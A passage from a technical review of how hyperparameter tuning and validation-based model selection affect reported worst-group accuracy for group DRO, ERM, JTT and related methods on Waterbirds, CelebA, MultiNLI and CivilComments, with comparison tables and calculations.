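| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO | Training runs (ERM / upweighting / group DRO) |
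|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) | 3 / 3 / 8 |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) | 3 / 3 / 8 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) | 1 / 1 / 1 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent, with the binomial standard deviation in brackets.*

On the image datasets, the authors tried three penalties for each method. Group DRO also had the six values of $C$, but they searched over these at only one penalty, which a footnote says was to avoid giving group DRO an advantage from extra hyperparameters. This description implies six group DRO runs at that penalty and one at each of the other two. On MultiNLI there was no penalty or adjustment to tune, so each method had one setting and three epochs to choose from.

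There are many more candidate models if the model from every epoch counts as one. If the Waterbirds runs lasted 300 epochs, as in the standard experiments, ERM had 900 candidates and group DRO had 2,400. On CelebA, with 50 epochs, ERM would have had 150 and group DRO 400.

Having eight runs instead of three can't explain the gap to ERM. In the previous section's example, where worst-group accuracy varies by 8 points between configurations, the five extra runs would add about 4 points, while the actual gaps are 28 and 41 points. The 4-point estimate is rough because the values of $C$ were not chosen at random.

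A four-point difference would matter much more in the comparison with upweighting, which trails group DRO by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. Without the adjustment, group DRO reached at most 86.0% on Waterbirds at the fixed settings, less than upweighting's 88.0%, though the 86.0% was measured without choosing the best epoch. The test samples are also small. If the errors are independent, the gap between group DRO and upweighting is about 2.0 standard errors on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA. The standard deviations in the table cover only the sampling of test examples, not variation between training runs with different random seeds.

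Group DRO in the original experiments may already include most of upweighting. The sample commands in the code from Sagawa and colleagues turn on group reweighting for group DRO on all three datasets, and their convergence proof also assumes equal sampling from every group. Upweighting alone accounted for 24.3 points of group DRO's 27.7-point gain over ERM on Waterbirds, and 35.5 of 41.1 points on CelebA. Most of the improvement on images therefore comes from fixed group balancing, which needs group labels on the training set just as group DRO does.

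MultiNLI is the exception, with upweighting scoring 1.6 points below ERM and group DRO 11.3 points above it. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized the rare group and hurt performance on the others. Group DRO's adaptive weights avoid this because a group's weight falls once the model fits it. The result comes from a single setting per method, so a different learning rate might have helped upweighting.

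Theory gives a reason to expect some difference between group DRO and training with fixed weights. Sagawa et al. prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters, the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, they construct a counterexample with two data points, where group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a loss of 1.0. The example proves that a gap is possible but does not predict its size on real data.

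### What a critic can fairly say

ERM was also selected by worst-group validation accuracy, so the gaps can't be due to only group DRO using the validation labels. However, compared with the standard settings, the search raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by only 3.7 points on Waterbirds, 6.7 on CelebA and 0.7 on MultiNLI, while it raised group DRO's by 14.5, 47.8 and 11.3 points.

ERM may do poorly on the rare groups at every setting, or the search may have missed settings where it does well. We can't tell which from these experiments, because ERM had only three runs on each image dataset and one on MultiNLI, with no independent search over learning rate, batch size or data augmentation. At least one of the three penalties was probably of little use for ERM, since full training at the strong penalty gave it a worst-group accuracy of 21.3% on Waterbirds. Later studies with wider searches found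 higher ERM scores on the same datasets.

The original validation sets may also suit worst-group selection better than ordinary validation data would. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. For MultiNLI, they replaced the standard split with one that put 20% of the data into validation and 30% into the test set, to measure the rare groups more accurately. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) calls a balanced validation set unrealistic and uses a random part of the training data instead. It otherwise follows the original protocol closely, and it too tunes group DRO more than the other methods. Every method gets a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and group DRO then gets an extra search over $C$ from 0 to 5.

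Other papers reused the protocol in ways that are less fair to ERM. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) tuned group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI over hyperparameter combinations based on the original ones, but for ERM on its image datasets it adapted hyperparameters from earlier work without tuning. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) named weight decay and $C$ as group DRO's key hyperparameters and used an unusually strong weight decay for it.

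The original scores are still in use. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) copies the group DRO results for Waterbirds and CelebA from the 2019 experiments without retraining. On those two datasets, it therefore compares newly trained models with the results of a search with eight runs.

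## Experiments that change only the selection rule

A researcher can measure the selection effect directly by training one set of models and choosing from it twice, once by worst-group accuracy and once by average accuracy. In 2021, Liu and colleagues did this on the standard datasets for three methods that train without group labels, and Idrissi and colleagues did it for seven methods, including ERM and group DRO.

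### Three methods that train without group labels

Liu and colleagues tuned CVaR DRO, LfF and JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA. For each method, they tried three pairs of learning rate and $\ell_2$ penalty from the original group DRO experiments, as well as different values of the method's own hyperparameters. On Waterbirds, for example, they tried three values of $\alpha$ for CVaR DRO and five values of the parameter that biases LfF's first network. They trained for up to 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA.

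| Method | Waterbirds, worst-group selection | Waterbirds, average-accuracy selection | CelebA, worst-group selection | CelebA, average-accuracy selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

*Test worst-group accuracy in percent.*

JTT's worst-group accuracy falls by 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA when models are selected by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. For the other methods, the drop ranges from 13.9 points for CVaR DRO on Waterbirds to 52.8 for LfF on CelebA. Every method loses more on CelebA than on Waterbirds, as expected, because the rarest group is a much smaller share of CelebA's validation set.

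The ranking of the methods also depends on the selection rule. On Waterbirds, JTT leads CVaR DRO by 10.8 points under worst-group selection but by only 0.5 points, or three or four test images, under average-accuracy selection. LfF and CVaR DRO swap places on both datasets. On Waterbirds, LfF is 2.1 points ahead under worst-group selection and 17.9 points behind under average-accuracy selection. Two papers could therefore rank the same methods differently on the same data because they used different selection rules.

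When selected by average accuracy, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. ERM selected by worst-group accuracy did better, at 72.6% and 47.2%, but only ERM used validation group labels, so this comparison is weak evidence about which training method is better. The original group DRO paper's ERM model, trained fully with standard settings, is a rough substitute for ERM selected without those labels. It scored 60.0% and 41.1%, so without validation group labels JTT seems to do about as well as untuned ERM.

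One likely reason is that some settings make JTT nearly the same as ERM. If the learning rate is high and the penalty weak, JTT's first network may classify almost every training example correctly by the time it stops training. JTT then has few misclassified examples to repeat, so the final network trains on nearly the original data. Liu and colleagues found that JTT worked well on Waterbirds when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse with much shorter or longer training.

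Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* that, for robust methods in general, selection by average validation accuracy will tend to pick a model that relies on the spurious attribute if any of the method's settings produces one. Such a model does well on validation data with the same correlation. They tested this on Waterbirds with ERM, LfF, JTT and MaskTune, which hides the parts of each image that an ERM model relied on most and then trains that model for one more epoch. For each method, the model with the highest average validation accuracy had lower test worst-group accuracy than the model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The robust models selected by average accuracy were also no better than a comparable ERM model.

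They summarize the loss as a "price of unawareness". Let $W(\gamma)$ be the test worst-group accuracy of configuration $\gamma$, and $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$ the configuration with the highest average validation accuracy. Then

$$\text{price of unawareness} = \frac{\max_{\gamma} W(\gamma)}{W(\gamma_{\text{avg}})}.$$

The ratio of a method's best test score to its score without validation labels is 1 if the method loses nothing without those labels. The scores from Liu and colleagues imply a ratio of at least 1.4 for JTT on Waterbirds, 2.0 for JTT on CelebA and 3.2 for LfF on CelebA. The ratio has two drawbacks. The best test score is partly luck, and the same loss in points gives a higher ratio for a weaker method.

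*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), which proposes a robust method for unknown groups, makes a similar comparison and finds the same qualitative result. The new method did better than earlier ones when all were selected using average validation accuracy, but worse than when it was selected using worst-group validation accuracy.

### Seven methods averaged over four datasets

Idrissi and colleagues tested group DRO under both selection rules, which none of the comparisons above did. They searched 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset. They report the drop in worst-group accuracy under average-accuracy selection as a mean over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

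| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group selection | Average-accuracy selection | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Class reweighting | no | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| JTT | no | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| ERM | no | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |

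*Mean test worst-group accuracy in percent. The scores under average-accuracy selection are the worst-group-selected scores minus the reported losses.*

Under worst-group selection, the best and worst methods are 10.9 points apart. For six of the seven methods, changing the selection rule lowers worst-group accuracy by more than that. The worst method in the table reaches 69.6% when tuned on group-labelled validation data, while the best method reaches 68.4% without it.

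Group DRO is the best method when the validation data has group labels, but without them it falls 2.8 points behind group subsampling. Class reweighting, which never needs group labels, then overtakes group reweighting and comes within 2.5 points of group DRO. JTT goes from 0.6 points ahead of ERM with the labels to 3.5 points behind without them. JTT and ERM use the same selection rule here, so this is better evidence against JTT without validation group labels than the comparison above, where their rules differed.

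The means don't show how the losses vary across datasets. JTT's average loss of 19.7 points is smaller than the loss Liu and colleagues found on either image dataset. Smaller losses on the text datasets or differences between the two searches could explain this.

### How much of group DRO's lead comes from selection

The four scores needed to separate training from selection are all in the table. Suppose a paper compares group DRO under worst-group selection with ERM under average-accuracy selection. Group DRO wins by $80.5 - 57.9 = 22.6$ points. Changing ERM's selection rule first and then the training method gives

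$$22.6 = \underbrace{(73.5-57.9)}_{\text{selection: }15.6} + \underbrace{(80.5-73.5)}_{\text{training: }7.0}.$$

Changing the training method first gives

$$22.6 = \underbrace{(65.6-57.9)}_{\text{training: }7.7} + \underbrace{(80.5-65.6)}_{\text{selection: }14.9}.$$

Selection therefore accounts for 66% to 69% of the mismatched gap, and training for the rest. Crediting all 22.6 points to the group DRO objective would overstate its effect about threefold. Validation labels don't explain group DRO's whole advantage either, because it still leads ERM by 7.7 points when neither method has them, slightly more than when both do.

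The order matters little because ERM and group DRO lose almost the same accuracy without the labels. The spread between the five repeat runs implies a standard error of about 0.7 points for the 7.0-point training effect, so the difference between 7.0 and 7.7 could be noise. That error doesn't include variation from the random draw of 50 combinations for each method.

The near-equal losses are surprising because tuning helped group DRO far more than ERM in the original experiments. The wider search plausibly explains the difference, because it found much better ERM models that selecting by average accuracy could miss.

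This split of the gain applies to papers that use validation group labels to select the group DRO model but not the ERM model. It doesn't apply to the original group DRO experiments, which used the same selection rule for both methods.

Even for such papers, the numbers depend on the set-up. The training effect is an average over datasets, and on individual datasets it ranges from under 2 points to over 10. Under the normal model described earlier, a selection effect of 15.6 points with 50 configurations would shrink to about 8 with five. The selection effect also depends on using average accuracy as the alternative selection rule. *Change is Hard* (2023) found that worst-class accuracy, which also needs no group labels, is a much better rule than average accuracy.

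### Why average accuracy selects worse models

Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker $\ell_2$ regularization and more training epochs. Both hurt group DRO, whose advantage in the original experiments depended largely on strong regularization or early stopping.

Idrissi and colleagues tracked worst-group accuracy during training for the five best configurations of each method. It peaked early and then fell for group DRO, group reweighting and class reweighting, but stayed more stable for group subsampling, especially on Waterbirds. Selecting by worst-group accuracy therefore stops training at different points for different methods.

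| Method | Waterbirds, out of 360 epochs | CelebA, out of 60 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Group DRO | 6.0 | 15.4 |
| Class reweighting | 109.4 | 18.8 |
| Group subsampling | 175.2 | 8.2 |
| ERM | 257.4 | 39.8 |

*Mean stopping epoch of the selected configuration over five runs.*

On Waterbirds, the selected group DRO model was trained for only one-sixtieth of the full run. It also used the strongest weight decay tried, 1.0, and the lowest learning rate. On CelebA, the selected model used the weakest weight decay tried, so early stopping, rather than weight decay, probably kept the network from memorizing the training data. ERM's best models, by contrast, trained for most of the available time on both datasets.

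Group subsampling trains for less time than its stopping epochs suggest, because an epoch on the subsampled Waterbirds data has 224 images instead of 4,795. Its 175 epochs cover about 39,000 images, compared with 29,000 for group DRO's six epochs. The full 360 epochs would cover no more images than 17 epochs on the full dataset. Some of group subsampling's apparent stability may therefore come from shorter training.

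Idrissi and colleagues also measured the effect of regularization separately by selecting only among models with the weakest weight decay and no early stopping. Compared with unrestricted selection, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO, 12 for group reweighting, 9.4 for ERM, 9.9 for JTT, 8.5 for class subsampling and 6.5 for class reweighting, but only 1.5 for group subsampling.

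For group DRO, the 10.3 points are about two-thirds of the 14.9 that it loses under average-accuracy selection. Weak regularization could therefore explain most of that loss, if average accuracy does select weakly regularized models. Group subsampling loses 10.4 points under average-accuracy selection, and weak regularization can't explain much of that. For group subsampling, average accuracy must also select a poor learning rate, batch size or stopping epoch.

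Theory for linear models may explain why subsampling needs less regularization. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, unregularized logistic regression converges to the boundary with the largest margin. Only the examples closest to that boundary determine where it lies. Giving an example more weight does not change which examples are closest, so reweighting does not change the boundary that training eventually reaches. Subsampling can move the boundary by removing some of those examples. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but the measured losses are consistent with this explanation.

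Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated task that has one reliable feature, one spurious feature that is easier to learn, and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the spurious feature for most examples and the noise features to memorize the exceptions. Group reweighting avoided this only with careful early stopping, whereas models trained with group subsampling learned to use the reliable feature.

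They add that early-stopped reweighting resembles subsampling, because the network has trained on the rare examples many times but not yet on all of the common ones. On Waterbirds, three epochs with balanced sampling draw about 3,600 images from each group. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 64 times on average, while roughly a third of the 3,498 landbirds on land have not appeared.

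Using average accuracy to decide when to stop can also end training too soon. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tracked a network as it trained on Waterbirds and found a period in which accuracy kept rising on birds with the "wrong" background but fell on birds with the usual one. Average accuracy dropped for a while before recovering, so a procedure that stops when it declines would miss the later improvement on the rare groups. This problem matters most for models that improve with long training, as ERM did in the table above. Group DRO has the opposite problem of stopping too late, because its worst-group accuracy peaks early.

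Idrissi and colleagues report that group DRO's five best configurations were within 1.9 points of each other on every dataset, compared with up to 6.2 points for ERM. They infer that methods with training group labels are less sensitive to hyperparameters. But those five were chosen from 50 by worst-group validation accuracy, so their similar scores show that several good configurations exist, not that selection matters little. The 14.9-point loss shows that selecting by average accuracy often fails to find a good one.

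### Cases where the selection rule matters less

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which tests robustness on images with artificially changed styles, found that in its setting with eight groups, tuning on average accuracy gave slightly better test worst-group accuracy than tuning on worst-group accuracy. With four or more groups, tuning on the mean accuracy of the three worst groups worked better than tuning on the single worst. This is probably because the lowest of several noisy accuracies is often low partly by chance, and averaging over three groups reduces that noise.

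In the *ShakyPrepend* simulation with 26,000 training points, worst-group tuning of one method, Sleeping Expert, also reduced worst-group loss only slightly and raised total loss substantially.

The training method can also make results depend less on the selection rule. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents CoBalT, which divides images into regions and clusters the regions into visual concepts, such as trees or water, without human labels. It then trains a classifier on data in which rare concepts and rare combinations of concept and class appear more often.

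The experiment compared three rules for choosing the stopping epoch: accuracy on the worst human-labelled group, accuracy on the worst group inferred from the concepts, and average accuracy.

| Dataset | Worst labelled group | Worst inferred group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6 (0.7) | 89.0 (1.6) | 90.6 (0.7) |
| CelebA | 88.0 (2.5) | 89.2 (1.2) | 81.1 (2.7) |
| Coloured digits | 79.0 (4.3) | 73.5 (2.1) | 74.5 (2.0) |

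*CoBalT's test worst-group accuracy in percent under each stopping rule, with the reported spread in brackets.*

When CoBalT's stopping epoch is chosen by average accuracy instead of with human group labels, its worst-group accuracy does not fall on Waterbirds and falls 6.9 points on CelebA. JTT lost 24.2 and 40.5 points on the same datasets, but these losses aren't directly comparable, because CoBalT's comparison changes only the stopping rule and JTT's also changes the hyperparameters. A method can look less dependent on group labels if the comparison changes only its stopping epoch.

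### A CelebA comparison that mixes selection rules

Arefin and colleagues also compare CoBalT with earlier methods on CelebA when no validation group labels are available. The comparison draws on several papers, and not all of its scores meet that condition.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Rule behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| LfF | 24.4 | average accuracy |
| CVaR DRO | 36.1 | average accuracy |
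| JTT | 40.6 | average accuracy |
| ERM | 47.7 | worst-group accuracy |
| MaskTune | 78.0 | no group labels, according to its developers |
| CoBalT | 81.1 | average accuracy |
| CoBalT | 89.2 | worst inferred group |

The ERM score, its average accuracy and the spread between runs all match those in *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), which selected every model by worst-group validation accuracy. Arefin and colleagues remark that without group-labelled validation data, many group inference methods do even worse than ERM, but this compares methods without those labels to an ERM model selected using them. The table therefore can't establish the remark, though it may still be true, since JTT fell below ERM in the matched comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

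The table's scores for LfF, CVaR DRO and JTT come from Liu and colleagues by way of *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022), so they don't count as a second experiment. *MaskTune*'s own comparison has a similar problem. It lists ERM as using no validation group labels, but its ERM accuracies (47.2% on the worst group and 95.6% on average) are identical to those of the ERM model that Liu and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy.

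In the rows without validation labels, the average accuracies for the other three methods also appear to come from different models than the worst-group accuracies. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list averages of 82.5% for CVaR DRO, 85.1% for LfF and 88.0% for JTT, both with and without validation labels. Liu and colleagues reported these averages for the models selected by worst-group accuracy. Models selected by average accuracy would almost certainly have higher averages. Taken at face value, the rows suggest that selecting by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy without improving the average.

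CoBalT still beats JTT by 40.5 points when both are selected by average accuracy, without group labels on the validation data. Its advantage over ERM is uncertain because the table has no ERM model selected the same way.

### Two standards of fairness

Comparing group DRO under worst-group selection with ERM under average-accuracy selection may or may not be fair, depending on the question. One standard is to use the same selection rule for both methods. This suits a researcher who wants to know what the group DRO objective contributes, and it gives the 7.0 or 7.7 points calculated above.

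The other standard requires equal access to labels, and it suits someone deciding what to annotate. A group DRO user already has group labels for the training set and can set some of those examples aside for validation, so requiring selection by average accuracy imposes a limit that would rarely exist in practice. An ERM user may have no group labels and therefore be unable to select by worst-group accuracy. In that case, the 22.6-point gap is a realistic difference between two projects, although it combines the effects of the labels and the training method.

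Equal access also means that each user may choose any method the available labels allow. The results from Idrissi and colleagues give the best option in each case.

| Group labels available | Best method | Mean worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Class reweighting | 63.1 |
| Training set, none used for selection | Group subsampling | 68.4 |
| Validation set only | Class reweighting | 76.2 |
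| Both | Group DRO | 80.5 |

*The first two rows use average-accuracy selection and the last two worst-group selection.*

Compared with having no group labels, labelling the validation set raises worst-group accuracy by 13.1 points, while labelling the training set raises it by only 5.3 if those labels aren't used for model selection. Labelling the training set as well as the validation set adds another 4.3 points, but on CelebA this would require annotating about eight times as many images as the validation set contains. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the method with the best test score, but they support the conclusion of Idrissi and colleagues that group labels matter most for model selection.

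When the smallest group is tiny, setting training examples aside for validation leaves few of that group for either validation or training. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training set would contain about 11 waterbirds on land, leaving only 45 for training. For a model that is 85% accurate on this group, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 11 points. A fifth of CelebA's training set would contain about 277 blond men, more than its actual validation set does, and the standard error at the same accuracy would be about 2 points.

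A user with validation labels can also train on them. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps a trained network and refits only its last layer on group-balanced data, which can come from the validation set. In the results collected by Arefin and colleagues, the validation-set version reaches 91.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO. A project that has labelled only its validation set can therefore consider DFR, as well as ERM with worst-group selection, as an alternative to group DRO.

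## Equal tuning for ERM on the four standard datasets

As researchers tuned ERM more thoroughly, group DRO lost most of its lead on the two image datasets and kept it on the two text datasets. The table shows ERM's results in the original experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the JTT comparison by Liu and colleagues, and the 50-configuration search by Idrissi and colleagues. All three studies selected models by worst-group validation accuracy for every method.

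| Dataset | ERM, original | ERM, JTT comparison | ERM, 50 configurations | Gap, original | Gap, JTT comparison | Gap, 50 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 72.6 | 85.5 | 27.7 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 47.2 | 79.7 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| CivilComments | – | 57.4 | 61.3 | – | 12.5 | 8.6 |

*Test worst-group accuracy in percent. Each gap is group DRO's score minus ERM's score in the same paper.*

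On Waterbirds, the gap between group DRO and ERM shrank by 26.1 points from the first paper to the last. ERM gained 21.8 points, and group DRO lost 4.3, falling from 91.4% to 87.1%. On CelebA, ERM gained 31.9 points and group DRO lost 2.0. The two CivilComments scores may not be comparable, because Liu and colleagues scored 16 overlapping groups and Idrissi and colleagues describe a version with four.

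### What the JTT comparison reran

According to its appendix, the JTT paper copies its group DRO scores on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI from the 2019 experiments. Liu and colleagues trained their own group DRO model only on CivilComments, without the group adjustment and with the step size $\eta_q$ fixed at its default of 0.01. They trained all the other methods themselves.

The methods also had very different numbers of settings. On the image datasets, ERM had 3 pairs of learning rate and $\ell_2$ penalty. CVaR DRO had 9 settings on Waterbirds and 12 on CelebA, and LfF had 15 on each. JTT had 9 on Waterbirds, not counting the choice of how many times to repeat misclassified examples. On the text datasets, ERM had only a choice of two optimizers. JTT had two lengths for the first training stage, three repetition factors and a separate choice of optimizer for each stage, which makes 24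 settings if Liu and colleagues tried every combination.

Liu and colleagues used the original code and the same three pairs, so a wider search doesn't explain ERM's 8.9-point gain on Waterbirds over the 2019 score. The one difference they mention is the batch size, which they reduced from 128 to 64 "for computational convenience". On CelebA they kept it at 128, and ERM's score stayed within a point of the old one. Two datasets aren't enough to prove that batch size caused the gain. But the copied group DRO score on Waterbirds came from a model trained with a batch size of 128, so the 18.8-point gap there is between models trained with different batch sizes.

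### Fifty configurations for every method

Idrissi and colleagues gave each of their seven methods 50 trials per dataset. They drew settings at random from three learning rates (0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001), five values of weight decay (0.0001 to 1, in factors of ten) and batch sizes that were powers of two, from 2 to 128 for images and from 2 to 32 for text. This grid has 105 combinations for each image dataset and 75 for each text dataset. JTT had two further settings to tune. The grid includes all three pairs of learning rate and weight decay that earlier papers used for ERM.

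The search used five training runs per combination, or 7,000 in total. Each run lasted 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets. Every reported score is the mean of five runs, so no score comes from a single lucky run.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 (3.7) | 85.5 (1.0) | 67.6 (1.2) | 61.3 (2.0) | 73.5 |
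| JTT | 75.6 (7.7) | 85.6 (0.2) | 67.5 (1.9) | 67.8 (1.6) | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 (2.2) | 86.1 (0.7) | 68.0 (1.9) | 67.5 (0.6) | 76.2 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 (2.3) | 89.1 (1.1) | 68.9 (0.8) | 71.8 (1.4) | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 (1.1) | 87.1 (3.4) | 78.0 (0.7) | 69.9 (1.2) | 80.5 |

*Test worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets.*

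Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds is about one standard error, so it could be chance. Its leads of about 4 standard errors on CelebA, 8 on CivilComments and 17 on MultiNLI are too large to be chance. The standard errors account for variation between runs, but not for which 50 combinations each method happened to draw.

Group DRO beats ERM by 8.6 points on CivilComments and 7.2 on CelebA. Class reweighting, which uses no group labels in training, beats ERM by 6.2 and 3.2 points respectively. Liu and colleagues also say that simply balancing the classes comes close to group DRO on CivilComments. Group subsampling needs the same labels as group DRO and does slightly better on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Group DRO has a large lead over every other method only on MultiNLI, where it is 8.4 points ahead of the second-best, group reweighting.

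Part of the reason is that the MultiNLI classes are already balanced, so class reweighting has almost nothing to correct. Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that balancing the groups is a drastic remedy for this dataset. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so the spurious attribute helps a model on few examples and the model still has to learn other features. Subsampling to the smallest group leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and early-stopped reweighting has a similar effect. Group DRO's adaptive weights are less drastic. Idrissi and colleagues show a sentence pair that group DRO classifies correctly and the balancing methods don't, but they picked it by hand and present it only as an illustration.

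### ERM with and without tuning

ERM's score on the text datasets barely depends on tuning. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* didn't tune ERM for worst-group accuracy and reported 67.5% on MultiNLI and 61.0% on CivilComments. The search over 50 combinations reached 67.6% and 61.3%. More tuning seems unlikely to close the gaps of 10.4 and 8.6 points.

On the image datasets, the same untuned ERM scored 68.9% on Waterbirds and 44.0% on CelebA, 16.6 and 35.7 points below the scores from the 50-configuration search. The two papers used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole difference, but the contrast with the text datasets is large.

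The feature-learning paper tested whether ERM already learns the features needed to do well on the rare groups by applying DFR, which refits only the last layer, to each trained network. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's stayed at about 90%. On most datasets, refitting did not improve the best group DRO models. Group DRO's advantage over ERM therefore lay mostly in how the last layer weighted the features, and hyperparameters can change that weighting too. On CelebA, for example, ERM without weight decay scored about 5 points lower than ERM with the best weight decay, although its features were at least as good.

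### How much of the gap JTT closes

Liu and colleagues report that JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, with no group labels on the training set. The share is

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{A(\text{JTT}) - A(\text{ERM})}{A(\text{DRO}) - A(\text{ERM})},$$

with every method under worst-group selection. In their results, the share is 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments, and the mean of the four is the published 75%. Dividing the mean accuracies instead gives 78%.

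With the means from Idrissi and colleagues, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{74.1-73.5}{80.5-73.5} \approx 9\%.$$

With equal tuning, most of group DRO's gain remains on CivilComments, but little or none remains on the other three datasets. The remaining shares are 6% on Waterbirds, −57% on CelebA, −1% on MultiNLI and 76% on CivilComments. Averaging them, as the original claim does, gives 6%, but that average is less reliable because the Waterbirds share divides by a gap of only 1.6 points.

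The better ERM baseline accounts for a little under half of the fall in the share. Replacing ERM's old mean with the new one in the JTT paper's results lowers the share from 78% to 46%. Most of the rest comes from JTT, whose mean was 3.3 points lower in the new experiments.

JTT's lower score may partly reflect how Idrissi and colleagues set it up. On MultiNLI, where JTT fell from 72.6% to 67.5%, Liu and colleagues had found it best to train the first model with plain stochastic gradient descent and the second with AdamW. Idrissi and colleagues trained all their text models with AdamW. They also used the same set of repetition factors (4, 5, 6, 20, 50 and 100) for every dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues tried only 4, 5 and 6 on text. About half of JTT's 50 trials on each text dataset would therefore have used a factor that its developers considered too high for text.

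On CelebA, JTT's mean of 75.6% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, based on a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If JTT had matched its old score of 81.1% on that dataset, it would have closed 28% of the overall gap instead of 9%. Across all four datasets, JTT leads ERM by 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 from run-to-run variation. The data are therefore consistent with JTT closing anywhere from none of the gap to nearly 40% of it, which is still far below 75%.

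In principle, JTT should never do worse than ERM when both have enough validation data, because JTT with a repetition factor of 1 is ERM. Neither paper's list of factors for the text datasets includes 1, and the list Idrissi and colleagues used for images doesn't either. Searches over these lists therefore can't select ordinary training when no JTT setting helps.

### Other explanations for the higher ERM scores

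Idrissi and colleagues wrote their own implementation, so ERM might have improved because of the code and not the search. Better code should have improved group DRO too, but its score fell on both image datasets. That drop may come from omitting the group adjustment $C$, though, since their search lists no values for it. Group DRO's new 87.1% on Waterbirds is close to the 86.0% it had reached without the adjustment at the original fixed settings.

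Random variation between runs is too small to explain the change. In the new experiments, ERM's standard deviation is 1.0 point on Waterbirds and 3.7 points on CelebA, while its gains over the JTT comparison are 12.9 and 32.5 points.

The selected settings suggest that the search improved ERM's score on both datasets, though different parts of the search mattered on each. On Waterbirds, the best ERM model used a batch size of 4, far below the 64 and 128 used in the earlier papers, and all five of ERM's best configurations used small batches. ERM's score thus rose each time the batch size fell. Smaller batches and higher learning rates both make each training step noisier.

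*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that higher learning rates help. Barsbey and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers at different learning rates on several kinds of data with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Higher rates consistently made the models more robust, and compared well with other hyperparameters and forms of regularization. Barsbey and colleagues connect this to confident errors on examples that break the correlation. These errors have a high loss, so they strongly influence the model's updates during training, somewhat as a higher group weight does in group DRO. Nobody has shown that this happened in the ERM search, and Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate, not the batch size.

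The best ERM model on CelebA used a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. The earlier searches included each of these values but paired that weight decay only with a learning rate of 0.00001. ERM's improvement may therefore come from a combination that those searches did not test.

The CelebA score of 79.7% nevertheless needs more confirmation than the Waterbirds one. Liu and colleagues tried the same learning rate and batch size with a weight decay of 0.01 and got no higher than 47.2%, so a tenfold increase in weight decay would have to add more than 30 points. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* found that varying the weight decay across its whole range changed ERM's score on CelebA by only about 5 points. None of that paper's 78 ERM models on CelebA, which differed in architecture and pretraining, exceeded 51% on the worst group.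 These models weren't tuned for the worst group, so they don't contradict the 79.7%, but they suggest that few settings score that high.

### Which methods depend most on the search

If a method needs a long hyperparameter search, only a few of its configurations should perform well, and accuracy should fall steeply after those. Idrissi and colleagues report the range of test worst-group accuracy across each method's five best configurations.

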